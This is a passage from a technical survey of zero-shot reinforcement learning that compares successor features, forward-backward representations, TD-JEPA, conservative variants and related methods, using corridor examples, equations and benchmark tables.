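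$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(s-g)}{12}\right)$$

This is highest in room $g$ and falls off on both sides, so the agent takes the shorter way round. Two features are enough for all twelve goals, but not for every reward. With equal rewards in two opposite rooms, the fitted cosines cancel and the weights are $(0,0)$ again.

When Touati and colleagues compared ten ways of obtaining features, Laplacian eigenfunctions were the only one that did consistently well.

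Bagot, Alegre and colleagues (2025), in *Successor Clusters*, group states by the number of steps between them and use membership of each group as a feature. The successor features then predict how much time a policy spends in each group, which makes them easy to interpret. Bagot and colleagues prove that, with enough groups, these features can approximate any reward that doesn't change too abruptly with distance (a Lipschitz reward). In the corridor, cell 3 could have a group to itself. In a large environment, a close approximation may need many groups, and extra features add errors of their own, as Di Ventura and colleagues' grid shows.

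### TD-JEPA: learning features and predictions together

Most of these methods learn the features first and then the successor features, with a different objective for each. The first stage does not ensure that the features will be easy to predict in the second, a problem Di Ventura and colleagues call "the curse of $\phi$".

Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, train both at once. In the simplest version, an encoder $\phi$ turns each state into features, and a predictor $T$ estimates from those features what the policy for $z$ will collect in future. The loss is the squared error in the Bellman equation:

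$$\left\lVert T(\phi(s),a,z) - \phi(s') - \gamma\,T(\phi(s'),a',z)\right\rVert^2$$

Because $\phi$ appears in both the predictor's input and the target, the encoder learns features that can be used to predict the long-run future. The algorithm needs only recorded transitions, without rewards.

Without safeguards, training could collapse by making all features zero, which would bring the loss to zero. The method prevents this by computing the target with slowly updated copies of the networks and penalising correlated features. Bagatella and colleagues also prove that an idealised version with linear predictors cannot collapse if it starts from suitably varied features. Their proofs about what the features represent assume that every move is as likely as its reverse. This assumption fails if, for example, a door locks behind the robot.

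The full method uses a state encoder to supply the input to the predictor and the policy, and a task encoder to supply the features for rewards. This allows control and rewards to use different information. For example, controlling a robot requires joint positions and velocities, but describing its errands may require only the building's layout. At test time, linear regression on the task features gives the reward weights, as in the corridor example, so the fitted reward may still differ from the true one.

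Bagatella and colleagues tested eight methods on 65 tasks in 13 simulated environments. Each environment had two kinds of input: direct measurements of the state and camera images. In four environments, which cover walking, running and navigation, reward functions define the tasks and the maximum return is 1,000. The other nine test whether a robot reaches a goal in a maze or moves objects correctly. The table includes BYOL-γ, which learns by predicting the features of future states, as TD-JEPA does, but for the states that the recorded behaviour goes on to visit rather than those that the method's own policies will visit.

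| Tasks and input | Laplacian | HILP | Forward-backward | BYOL-γ | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tasks, images (return) | 293 | 391 | 456 | 582 | 629 |
| Reward tasks, measurements (return) | 591 | 620 | 648 | 645 | 661 |
| Goal tasks, images (% success) | 31 | 33 | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| Goal tasks, measurements (% success) | 15 | 38 | 39 | 30 | 38 |

TD-JEPA has a clear lead only on reward tasks from images. In the other three rows it matches or nearly matches the best method, and no other method does as well across all four. Laplacian features, the reliable choice in the earlier comparison, have the lowest average of all eight methods in every row except goal tasks from images.

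The averages don't show the large differences between tasks. Working from measurements, TD-JEPA moved a single cube correctly in 34% of attempts and HILP in 74%. In one of the mazes, TD-JEPA reached 20% of goals and the forward-backward method 52%. Working from images, no method moved two cubes correctly in more than 3% of attempts.

Some of the progress also has little to do with features. When Bagatella and colleagues gave every method an explicit state encoder and comparable tuning, methods from two earlier papers scored 1.3 and 2.4 times as high on images as they had in those papers.

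## Forward-backward representations for any reward in one environment

Successor features only help with rewards that the features can express, and someone has to choose the features before the reward is known. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) avoids this choice by predicting how often the agent will visit each state. Its method, the forward-backward representation (FB), learns two functions from transitions without rewards. Given a reward function, it finds a policy by taking a single average.

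### Two functions and a family of policies

Let $M^\pi(s,a,s')$ be the successor representation (expected discounted visits to $s'$) for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Counting starts with the next state, and the agent receives the reward $r(s')$ on entering $s'$, so

$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\, r(s')$$

In continuous spaces, $M$ counts visits to regions instead of single states, and its name is then the successor measure.

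Every policy has its own $M$, so storing them all is impossible. FB approximates them for a family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each task vector $z$ of $d$ numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

The forward function $F$ describes where the agent will go from $s$, the backward function $B$ describes $s'$ as a place to arrive at, and $\rho(s')$ is the share of $s'$ among the recorded states. $F$ also defines the policies:

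$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)\cdot z$$

When someone specifies a reward, the agent averages $B$ over the recorded states, weighted by the reward, and uses the result as its task vector:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[B(s)\,r(s)\right]$$

Substituting the approximation of $M$ into the formula for $Q$ turns the sum over $s'$ into the average that defines $z_r$, so $Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) = F(s,a,z)\cdot z_r$ for every policy in the family. The policy with $z = z_r$ has Q-value $F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r$, and by definition it always takes the action that maximises this value. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own Q-values is optimal. If the factorisation is exact for every $z$, the family therefore contains an optimal policy for every bounded reward on states, and computing the average gives the $z$ for that policy.

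A known goal $g$ requires no averaging, because $z = B(g)$ gives the same policy. Touati and Ollivier also subtracted from $z$ a multiple of $B$ at forbidden positions. Their agents reached the goal while avoiding those positions in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in Ms. Pac-Man.

### The exact case in the corridor

With few enough states, one can write down an exact solution. Let $B(s)$ be the unit vector for $s$ (a 1 in position $s$ and zeros elsewhere) divided by $\rho(s)$. The division cancels the weighting in the average:

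$$z_r = \sum_s \rho(s)\,r(s)\,\frac{e_s}{\rho(s)} = \sum_s r(s)\,e_s = r$$

The task vector is the list of rewards. With this $B$, entry $s'$ of $F(s,a,z)$ must equal $M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')$, so $F$ is the list of expected visits and $F\cdot z$ is the Q-value.

Take the five-cell corridor again, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 for entering cell 5, so that $z = (0,0,0,0,1)$. From cell 3, the forward vectors are

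- $(0, 0, 0, 1, 0.9)$ after a step right,
- $(0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729)$ after a step left, because the agent then turns round and walks back.

Their inner products with $z$ are 0.9 and 0.729, so the agent goes right.

If the reward is instead 1 for each step into cell 3, then $z = (0,0,1,0,0)$. The policy for this $z$ repeatedly steps out of cell 3 and back, and the third entry of its forward vector is $0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots = 4.74$. Successor features for the two ends of the corridor did not produce this behaviour.

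### Training without rewards

The expected visits to $s'$ are the probability of landing there on the next step, plus $\gamma$ times the expected visits from wherever the agent lands. FB training minimises the squared error in this relation. In the version that Touati and colleagues used in 2023, the loss is, up to a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(F(s_t,a_t,z)\cdot B(s') - \gamma\,\bar F(s_{t+1},\pi_z(s_{t+1}),z)\cdot \bar B(s')\big)^2\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s_t,a_t,z)\cdot B(s_{t+1})\right]$$

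Here $(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is a recorded transition, $s'$ is a recorded state drawn independently, $z$ is random, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The squared term makes the prediction for $s'$ agree with the discounted prediction one step later. The last term raises the prediction for the state the agent entered.

That last term comes from multiplying out the square, and it makes training practical. In a continuous space the agent almost never lands exactly on a randomly chosen $s'$, so training that relied on such matches would get no signal. With this term, every transition provides a signal, and $\rho$ itself can be unknown as long as the algorithm can sample from it.

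Doubling $F$ and halving $B$ leaves their product unchanged, so an added penalty keeps the components of $B$ uncorrelated and equally scaled. When actions are continuous, a separate policy network learns to approximate the best action. As with successor features, Touati and colleagues also trained the product $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$ directly. Unlike the simplest version of TD-JEPA, FB cannot collapse to all zeros, because zeros do not satisfy the equation for visits.

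### What a small dimension loses

The exact solution for the corridor has one dimension per state. If rewards may also depend on the action, Touati and Ollivier prove that one dimension per state-action pair is enough. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that no representation with fewer dimensions is exact. An exact solution in a continuous space would need infinitely many dimensions, but the 2023 experiments used 50 or 100.

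With fewer dimensions, any reward uncorrelated with $B$ gets $z = 0$, as if there were no reward. Touati and colleagues show that $F$ contains the successor features of a rescaled $B$. FB therefore guarantees an optimal policy only for weighted sums of $B$'s components, much as successor features do for weighted sums of their own features. Unlike successor features, FB learns these components by predicting visits, so researchers don't have to supply them or choose a separate method for learning them.

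Zheng and colleagues also prove that, with too few dimensions, the error in the predicted optimal value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. This is less serious than it sounds, because if a reward gets $z = 0$, multiplying it by 100 also multiplies the error by 100 without making the policy any worse relative to the best one.

A small representation tends to keep gradual variation across the environment and lose mostly local detail, because differences between neighbouring states fade quickly from long-run predictions. In the ring of twelve rooms, suppose $B$ consists of the two slowest waves, one sine and one cosine. A reward of 1 in a single room then becomes 0.17 in that room and 0.14 in each neighbouring room. Adding the next two waves gives 0.33 and 0.23, and only the full set of twelve features restores the original 1 and 0. With few features, the agent still heads for the right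 part of the ring, but it gains so little from the final step that a small error in $F$ may leave it in a neighbouring room.

Touati and Ollivier saw this in a maze of four rooms. With 25 dimensions, the agent often stopped right beside its goal, and with 75 the predicted values were much sharper. They point out that a designer can use fewer dimensions by giving $B$ only the part of the state that matters for rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, $F$ received screen images and $B$ received only the player's position. About 100 dimensions were then enough for navigation, and with the best number of dimensions FB matched a goal-reaching method that used hindsight relabelling. However, such an agent can represent only rewards that depend on position.

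Even if training is imperfect, the policy's loss is bounded. If $F\cdot B$ differs from $M/\rho$ by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the data, for every starting state and action, then the policy's return is at most $3\epsilon\,r_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimum, where $r_{max}$ is the largest absolute reward. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards between 0 and 1, that is $60\epsilon$, while the highest possible return is 20. The bound is therefore uninformative once $\epsilon$ reaches 1/3. Since $M/\rho$ averages 20, that is an error of only about 1.7%, so experiments are needed to tell whether FB works in practice.

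### The 2023 comparison and later ones

Touati and colleagues compared FB with successor features built on ten feature sets, ranging from random features to Laplacian eigenfunctions. The 13 simulated tasks were reaching 20 goals in a maze (counted as one task) and four tasks each for a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot. They trained every method offline on three replay buffers (stores of recorded transitions) collected without task rewards by the exploration algorithms RND, APS and Proto. They ran ten random seeds for each of 403 combinations of method, task and buffer, which was a large test for its time.

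After training, each method received 10,000 states with their rewards or, in the maze, just the goal. The baseline was TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained separately for each task on the same buffer with the true rewards. FB reached 81% of TD3's performance on average and 85% on the RND buffer. Laplacian features came second with 74%.

The 85% is relative to what TD3 could learn from the same recordings, so it does not measure absolute performance. On the Proto buffer, for example, TD3 did badly on every task with the four-legged robot. All the environments were deterministic, and Touati and colleagues caution that the conclusions may differ in random ones.

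FB has not led in every comparison. In the TD-JEPA experiments, it was well behind on reward tasks with image inputs. Earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks, so Zheng and colleagues reimplemented seven methods with the same settings wherever possible. The table gives some of their results. ICVF, like HILP, learns how far states are from goals, and one-step FB is their simplified version of FB.

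| Tasks | Laplacian | HILP | ICVF | TD-JEPA | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 228 | 393 | 619 | 316 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah (return) | 125 | 116 | 187 | 185 | 271 | 378 |
| Four-legged robot (return) | 462 | 352 | 546 | 461 | 246 | 645 |
| Large maze (% success) | 9 | 34 | 23 | 14 | 25 | 30 |
| Moving one cube (% success) | 6 | 30 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

FB still beats Laplacian features in three of these five rows, but it scores lowest with the four-legged robot and when moving a cube. TD-JEPA was slightly ahead of FB on reward tasks from measurements in its own paper, but here it is behind FB with the walker and the cheetah. Implementation may well affect these scores as much as the choice of method.

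Zheng and colleagues trace part of FB's trouble to a circular dependency in its training. $F$ has to predict the visits of $\pi_z$, but $\pi_z$ changes whenever $F$ does. The usual proof that value learning converges therefore doesn't apply, although FB might still converge. In an example with three states and three actions, FB still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps.

One-step FB removes this circular dependency by predicting only the visits of the behaviour policy, which collected the data. $F$ no longer needs $z$ as an input, and the next action in the loss comes from the dataset. In the three-state example, its errors fell below $10^{-7}$ within 40,000 steps, though it had an easier, fixed target. At test time the agent takes the action with the highest $F(s,a)\cdot z_r$, which amounts to one round of policy improvement.

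This scored 1.4 times as high as FB on average across ten domains, though it did worse in two of them. But Di Ventura and colleagues point out that the predicted visits keep the timing of the recorded behaviour, so the resulting policy may be suboptimal even if the data cover every state and action.

### Trading one error for another

Di Ventura and colleagues offer a way to compare all these methods on paper. They bound the loss from a zero-shot policy $\pi$ by three kinds of error:

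$$\lVert Q^*_r - Q^\pi_r\rVert \le C_1\,\varepsilon_{inference} + C_2\,\varepsilon_{reward} + C_3\,\varepsilon_{approx}$$

Inference error arises when the method cannot carry out exactly the step from representation to policy. Reward error comes from replacing the true reward with an encoded version. Approximation error comes from limited data and imperfect networks. The constants depend on the method, and so do the sources of error:

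| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored successor features | No stored policy suits the task | The features cannot express the reward | Errors for each stored policy |
| Universal successor features | None | The features cannot express the reward | Errors in generalising across tasks |
| Forward-backward | $F$ and $B$ cannot reproduce the visits exactly | None | Errors in generalising across tasks |

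FB's reward error is given as "none" partly because of how errors are classified in the bound. A reward uncorrelated with $B$ still gets the task vector 0, but the resulting loss of performance is included in the bound's term for inexact factorisation. Di Ventura and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are closely related.

They measured the terms in Four Rooms, the deterministic grid described earlier, with 104 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.95$. Each test reward was highest at a goal and decreased away from it. For FB, they computed $B$ directly from the training policies' visits, which avoids the training difficulties that Zheng and colleagues describe.

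As the dimension grew, FB's inference error fell because $F$ and $B$ could reproduce the visits more closely. It was still FB's largest error, and the approximation error rose. Universal successor features had no reward error once the features were fine enough, but their approximation error rose too. Stored successor features needed more policies as the features became finer, but had a much smaller approximation error because nothing had to generalise across tasks. The total error was similar for all three methods.

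Under this split, an unusual test reward increases the approximation error for FB and universal successor features, because the model has to generalise further from its training tasks, whereas for stored successor features it increases the inference error, because no stored policy is close.

### Task vectors that sharpen in stages

If blurred rewards are the main problem, a more expressive task vector ought to help. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, divide $z$ into blocks and calculate them in order:

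$$z_1 = \mathbb{E}[r(s)\,B_1(s)], \qquad z_2 = \mathbb{E}[r(s)\,B_2(s,z_1)], \qquad \dots$$

For a delivery robot, the first block might show that the reward is somewhere in the east wing. The second block can then use features that distinguish the rooms in that wing and ignore the rest of the building. Adding two rewards always adds their task vectors in ordinary FB, but not necessarily in this method. Cetin and colleagues prove that two blocks are enough to represent any mapping from rewards to task vectors.

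They also changed how the policy learns from fixed data, by using advantage weighting. Like the last step of IQL, this favours the better recorded actions, but it uses $F\cdot z$ to measure how good they are. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) uses conservative value estimates for a similar purpose.

Advantage weighting made the larger difference. With a simulated robot arm that had to reach precise positions, it more than doubled FB's score at the best dimension, and the staged features added about 15%. On walking and running tasks absent from the training data, the staged features gave a slight further gain, except with a humanoid. Without advantage weighting, FB's score with the humanoid was close to zero. But on purely exploratory recordings, advantage weighting lowered scores. Cetin and colleagues conclude that expressiveness probably doesn't limit FB in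 these environments, and suggest that the reason may be poor exploration in the data or the simplicity of the tasks.

The full method also did well on D4RL, a standard set of offline benchmarks. Its scores on nine locomotion datasets totalled 720. Among methods trained separately on each task with the rewards, IQL totalled 693 and the best totalled 753. On one walker dataset, the full method scored 90, compared with 0.5 for ordinary FB.

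These results are weaker evidence about changed rewards than they seem. Most of the D4RL recordings come from agents that were already pursuing the test task, and cloning just the best tenth of them gives a total score of 666. So the method, without having seen the rewards, recovered a task that its data demonstrated.

### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some aims cannot be written as a reward for each state and action. For example, a security robot might need to divide its time evenly between two corridors so that its movements are hard to predict. A reward for being in the less-visited corridor would depend on the robot's history. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives $f(M^\pi)$, where $M^\pi$ is the policy's expected visits and $f$ is any differentiable function.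 An ordinary return is the special case in which $f$ is linear.

Their simplest example has one state and two actions, and the aim is to use both actions equally. FB's rule picks the action with the highest value, so it may produce only the two policies that always repeat one action, which are as predictable as possible. This wouldn't matter for an ordinary reward, because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

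Soft FB adds a bonus for randomness to the value and chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the result. If two actions have the same value, the agent chooses them equally often. If one is ahead by 1.1, the agent chooses it about three times as often, since $e^{1.1} \approx 3$. After a rescaling, the length of the task vector controls the randomness. A length of 0 gives uniformly random actions, and lengths close to 1 give nearly deterministic ones.

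Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues prove that, with exact training, this family contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best one for any such objective. They prove only that a suitable task vector exists, and averaging over rewards cannot find it. The agent therefore tries many vectors, estimates $f$ for each from the predicted visits, and keeps the best. Training still needs no knowledge of the objective, but the search means the method does not meet Di Ventura and colleagues' strict standard for zero-shot methods, which requires extracting the policy instantly.

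### Humanoid robots

A humanoid has many joints and falls over easily, so undirected exploration rarely produces useful movement. Cetin and colleagues found that even TD3, trained for a single task, had trouble learning from data collected this way. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) added recordings of human movement without action or reward labels. Its method, FB-CPR, trains the usual forward and backward functions while a discriminator network pushes the policies towards movements that resemble the recordings. The trained humanoid could follow a given motion, reach a pose or maximise a new reward without further training.

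FB-CPR learns online in a simulator, where the agent can try out its own policies and correct its mistakes. Its success therefore doesn't show what FB could learn about humanoid control from a fixed dataset. In late 2025, BFM-Zero applied the approach to a physical robot, the Unitree G1. It also trains online in simulation, with randomised physics, and then runs the same policy on the robot. Its tests on the robot combine a new task with a change of dynamics, since no simulator matches a real robot exactly.

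## Training from a fixed dataset when the reward comes later

When the reward is chosen after the data is collected, the people who collected it didn't know which actions would matter. Exploration algorithms produce varied data, but Jeen points out that real datasets are small and homogeneous. They usually come from a controller performing one task.

### A corridor in which the agent only went right

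Suppose every recorded trip in the five-cell corridor starts in cell 3 and goes right, to cell 4 and then to cell 5. The new reward is 1 for entering cell 1, so every recorded step earns 0. The data doesn't show what happens when the agent presses "left". A corridor with a broken left button would have produced the same recordings, so no algorithm can learn from them that going left leads to the reward.

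What the agent does instead depends on guesses. Suppose the network outputs 0.2 for going left from cell 3 and 0.5 for going left from cell 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for going right from cell 3 is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Going right then looks better in cell 3 and going left looks better in cell 4, so the agent walks back and forth between them and earns nothing. A pessimistic algorithm lowers both guesses below 0, so the agent walks to cell 5, which also earns nothing.

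The agent can stitch together parts of different trips to get from cell 3 to cell 1, even if no trip in the data goes all the way. Suppose we add some trips that step left from cell 3 to cell 2 and then turn round, and others that start in cell 2 and step left to cell 1. Q-learning gives a value of 1 to going left from cell 2, and therefore 0.9 to going left from cell 3.

### Relabelling the data and learning again

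The most direct procedure is to calculate the new reward for every recorded transition and run an offline algorithm on the relabelled data. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, did this with transitions that an exploration algorithm had collected without any task. They relabelled the transitions for each task and trained a policy on them. The datasets, called ExORL, have since become a standard test for zero-shot methods.

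Each new reward requires a full training run. This took Yarats and colleagues about two hours on one GPU, which is slow if instructions change daily. But the algorithm uses the true reward, without compressing it into a task vector, and learns only one policy. Its score is therefore a good reference for the performance a dataset allows, though not an upper bound, since a better algorithm may score higher with the same data.

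Yarats and colleagues measured how much the purpose for which data is collected matters. They recorded a TD3 agent while it learned to make the two-legged walker stand, and an exploration algorithm that had no task. They then trained TD3 offline on each dataset for standing, walking, running and flipping. The exploratory data gave scores 106% higher on average. The standing data worked well for standing but not for the other tasks.

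When a quarter of the recordings were exploratory and the rest came from an agent pursuing one task, TD3 did almost as well on a different task as it did with exploratory data alone. Rewarding a single agent for both the task and exploration was less reliable. Data collected this way for standing also helped with walking, which requires standing, but data for running forwards did not transfer to running backwards.

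The best algorithm also depended on the data. On exploratory recordings, plain TD3 usually did better than three methods designed for offline learning. On single-task recordings, the best was TD3+BC, which adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. This penalty helps when the recorded actions suit the task and the data contain few alternatives, but it hinders learning when the actions served another purpose.

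Exploration can also fail to collect useful data. With a simulated robot arm, purely random actions produced better data than any of the exploration algorithms, because the algorithms drove the arm into positions outside its workspace. For the running cheetah, no exploratory dataset produced a near-optimal policy.

### Learning the dynamics and planning

A changed reward leaves the dynamics alone, so an agent can learn a model of the dynamics once and use it for any reward. The model $f$ predicts the next state from the current state and action. At test time, the agent imagines many sequences of $H$ actions and looks for the one with the highest predicted return under the new reward:

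$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} r(\hat s_t), \qquad \hat s_t = f(\hat s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \quad \hat s_0 = s$$

It carries out the first action, observes where it ends up, and plans again.

An early large test had mixed results. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) studied MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model. They trained it online on 500 levels of each Procgen game. After 30 million frames, it did better on unseen levels than the best earlier methods did after 200 million, and an extra loss for predicting observations improved it further. They also trained it on 45 of the 50 simulated robot-arm tasks in Meta-World. The same techniques helped less on the held-out tasks, which have new reward functions.

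Part of the reason may be that MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, values and actions for the training tasks and does not have to represent the next state. That is enough for a new level of the same game, but planning for a new reward function requires predicted states to apply it to.

More recent models predict states and leave rewards out of training. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a planner that uses such a model with HILP and four goal-reaching methods on 23 datasets from two simple navigation environments. The model compresses each image into a short vector and predicts the next vector. To reach a goal, the planner minimises the predicted distance to the goal's vector. To avoid that place instead, it maximises that distance, without retraining. Of the six methods, only the planner was competitive in every kind of test, including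 new tasks and new layouts. It still reached almost half its goals when trained on just a few thousand transitions.

With plenty of good data, however, it was the worst of the six methods. It reached 80% of goals in an environment with two rooms joined by a door, while the others reached between 86% and 100%. When Sobal and colleagues removed every trajectory that passed through the door, the planner fell to 34% and the goal-reaching methods to between 8% and 26%, but HILP still reached every goal. Its policy follows directions on a learned map, and the map apparently extended across the gap in the data. The result is impressive, although the right direction is easy to guess in an environment this simple.

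A planner also needs a way to apply the new reward to its predictions. If those predictions are compressed vectors, the planner can reward closeness to a goal, but it can't penalise entering the lobby unless something in the vector identifies the lobby. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, make part of the model's state symbolic and define the reward on that part alone. The model can then adapt to any new reward defined over the same symbols without more interaction with the environment.

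Planning moves computation from training to action, since the agent has to search at every step. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), longer plans improved zero-shot adaptation but required more computation. Short plans can favour a quick gain that leads to a worse state. If 1 point is one step away and 10 points are eight steps away in the other direction, an agent that looks five steps ahead takes the 1 point. Adding an estimated value for the last state of the plan corrects this, but values depend on the reward, so the agent would need a new estimate when the reward changes.

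A model also doesn't fill gaps in the data. In the right-only corridor, its prediction for "left" is a guess. A planner that searches thousands of action sequences will tend to find those for which such guesses overestimate how good the outcome would be.

### Why one policy for every reward is fragile

Successor-feature and forward-backward methods do most of their computation before the reward is known, and then need only a regression or an average. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen reported that relabelling and retraining took about four GPU hours per task. Forward-backward (FB) training took about four hours for all the tasks of one robot, and the conservative versions described below took about twelve.

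| Procedure | Before the reward is known | For each new reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel and learn again | Nothing | 2 to 4 GPU hours | Slow to respond |
| Learn the dynamics and plan | Train one model | A search at every step | Errors in the model, short plans |
| Pre-train a general policy | 4 to 12 GPU hours per robot | One average or regression | Wrong values for unrecorded actions |

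The weakness in the bottom row comes from FB's training target, which depends on the action that $\pi_z$ would take in the next state. A single-task method has only one policy to evaluate this way, whereas FB has an unlimited number, most of which are for tasks that the recorded agent never attempted. These policies therefore often choose actions that the data don't contain.

Linear values make it hard to be cautious about all of these tasks at once. If the forward vector for an unrecorded action is wrong by $\delta$, the action's value is wrong by $\delta \cdot z$. If $\delta$ is the same for every task, an underestimate for $z$ is an overestimate of the same size for $-z$. Random task vectors are distributed symmetrically, so the action is overvalued for half of all tasks. Training can avoid this only if $F$ makes different errors for different task vectors, which is possible because $F$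 takes $z$ as an input. But the ordinary FB loss does not encourage underestimates.

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen saw the overestimation in a maze. As they made the dataset smaller or less varied, the predicted values rose, although the resulting policies scored badly. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found similar errors in the predicted visits. FB trained on exploratory walker data predicted many negative visit counts, which are impossible, and some enormous ones.

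These are useful warning signs because anyone can check them without running the policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.98$, for example, no true value can exceed 50.

### Conservative forward-backward training

The remedy that Jeen, Bewley and Cullen propose extends conservative Q-learning to all task vectors. Apart from a term for randomness, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{FB} + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s,\,z,\,a\sim\mu}\left[F(s,a,z)\cdot z\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D,\,z}\left[F(s,a,z)\cdot z\right]\right)$$

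where $D$ is the dataset and $\mu$ favours the actions with the highest current values. The added terms are the usual penalty on unrecorded actions, applied for each $z$ separately. They call this value-conservative FB. A measure-conservative version replaces the last $z$ in each product with $B(s')$ for a recorded state $s'$, and so lowers the predicted visits that follow an unrecorded action.

Their simplest demonstration resembles the corridor, except that the data are sufficient. They removed all leftward actions from recordings of a maze, but the agent starts in the top left and can reach either of two goals without going left. Ordinary FB overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal, whereas value-conservative FB reached both.

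They then cut three ExORL datasets to 100,000 transitions each and tested the methods on 17 tasks with four simulated bodies. FB scored 99 overall, the measure-conservative version 136 and the value-conservative version 148. The conservative versions also beat conservative Q-learning trained separately on each task with its true reward, by 11% and 20%. On the full datasets, the same three FB methods scored 256, 271 and 267, so conservatism did not lower the overall score when data were plentiful. Every method did badly on 100,000 transitions from random actions, as expected if the data lack useful behaviour.

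One variant applied the penalty only to tasks of reaching a recorded state. It scored 108, so the penalty works better when it also covers random directions. Bendib and colleagues improved performance by drawing training tasks from the data instead of at random, but that choice serves a different purpose. Tasks from the data provide a clear signal about which behaviours to learn, while the penalty has to suppress false values wherever they might arise. Nobody seems to have tested drawing tasks from the data while also applying the penalty to random directions.

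Data from agents pursuing a single task were harder to learn from. On D4RL recordings of a walker and a cheetah, FB reached 10% of the score of conservative Q-learning. The conservative versions of FB scored several times as high as FB but still below conservative Q-learning. These tests kept the reward that the recorded agents had pursued, so they measure FB's performance on narrow data but not on a new task. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen think that narrow data require more careful tuning of the penalty's weight.

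Later training may not repair a poor start. In Jeen's thesis, models that had trained on 100,000 random transitions continued training on a full exploratory dataset. After 250,000 steps, they did no better than models trained from scratch.

### Learning from recorded actions only

An alternative to lowering the values of unrecorded actions is to avoid asking for them. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues do this in a method called BREEZE, which extends implicit Q-learning (IQL) to every task vector. It learns a value $V(s,z)$ for each state and task, and trains the forward function towards

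$$F(s,a,z)\cdot z \;\approx\; r_z(s') + \gamma V(s',z)$$

This target contains no action chosen by the policy. The policy then learns by weighted cloning, as in IQL. Different tasks may require quite different actions in the same state, so the policy is a diffusion model, the type of network used to generate images, which can represent several distinct options. It proposes a few actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest value. BREEZE also uses larger, attention-based networks for $F$ and $B$.

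On the full ExORL datasets, BREEZE scored highest in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and robot, and HILP scored highest in the other three. With 100,000 transitions, BREEZE beat FB and both conservative versions of FB in eleven of the twelve. The exception was the four-legged robot with Proto data, where BREEZE scored 181 and measure-conservative FB scored 240.

In the same experiments, FB averaged 193 over the twelve small datasets, the measure-conservative version 198, the value-conservative version 211 and BREEZE 311. The value-conservative version beat FB by only 9%, compared with 50% in the original paper. The two papers used different datasets and tasks and combined their scores differently, but the benefit of the penalty depends on the setting.

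BREEZE's scores are also somewhat inflated, because Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues tested every method throughout training and reported its best result. Someone with only a dataset can't choose the stopping point this way, because it requires running the policy on the test tasks. The diffusion model requires more computation and doesn't always improve the score. With exploratory data, a simpler policy scored 707 on the walker, against 693 for the full method, but only 530 on the four-legged robot, against 725.

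### Features from predicting the next state

FB learns its features and its policies together, so a bad estimate for an unrecorded action can make the features worse for every task. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Its method, RLDP, learns features $\phi$ by predicting the features of the next few states from the current state and the recorded actions. This stage involves no policy, so it uses only recorded actions.

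Prediction alone makes the features of different states increasingly alike, so RLDP, like TD-JEPA, adds a penalty that keeps them varied:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\left\lVert \hat\phi_t - \phi(s_t)\right\rVert^2 + \lambda\left\lVert \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top\right] - I\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat\phi_t$ is the prediction for step $t$. The features then stay fixed while a second stage learns successor features and policies, much as FB does.

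Jajoo and colleagues tested new rewards on exploratory data and, separately, the original rewards on six narrow D4RL datasets. The table gives averages over the tasks in each group. The PSM method learns to predict visits for a fixed collection of policies.

| Test | FB | HILP | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data (return) | 595 | 348 | 689 | 621 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data (return) | 586 | 194 | 626 | 610 |
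| Four-legged robot, exploratory data (return) | 569 | 290 | 619 | 613 |
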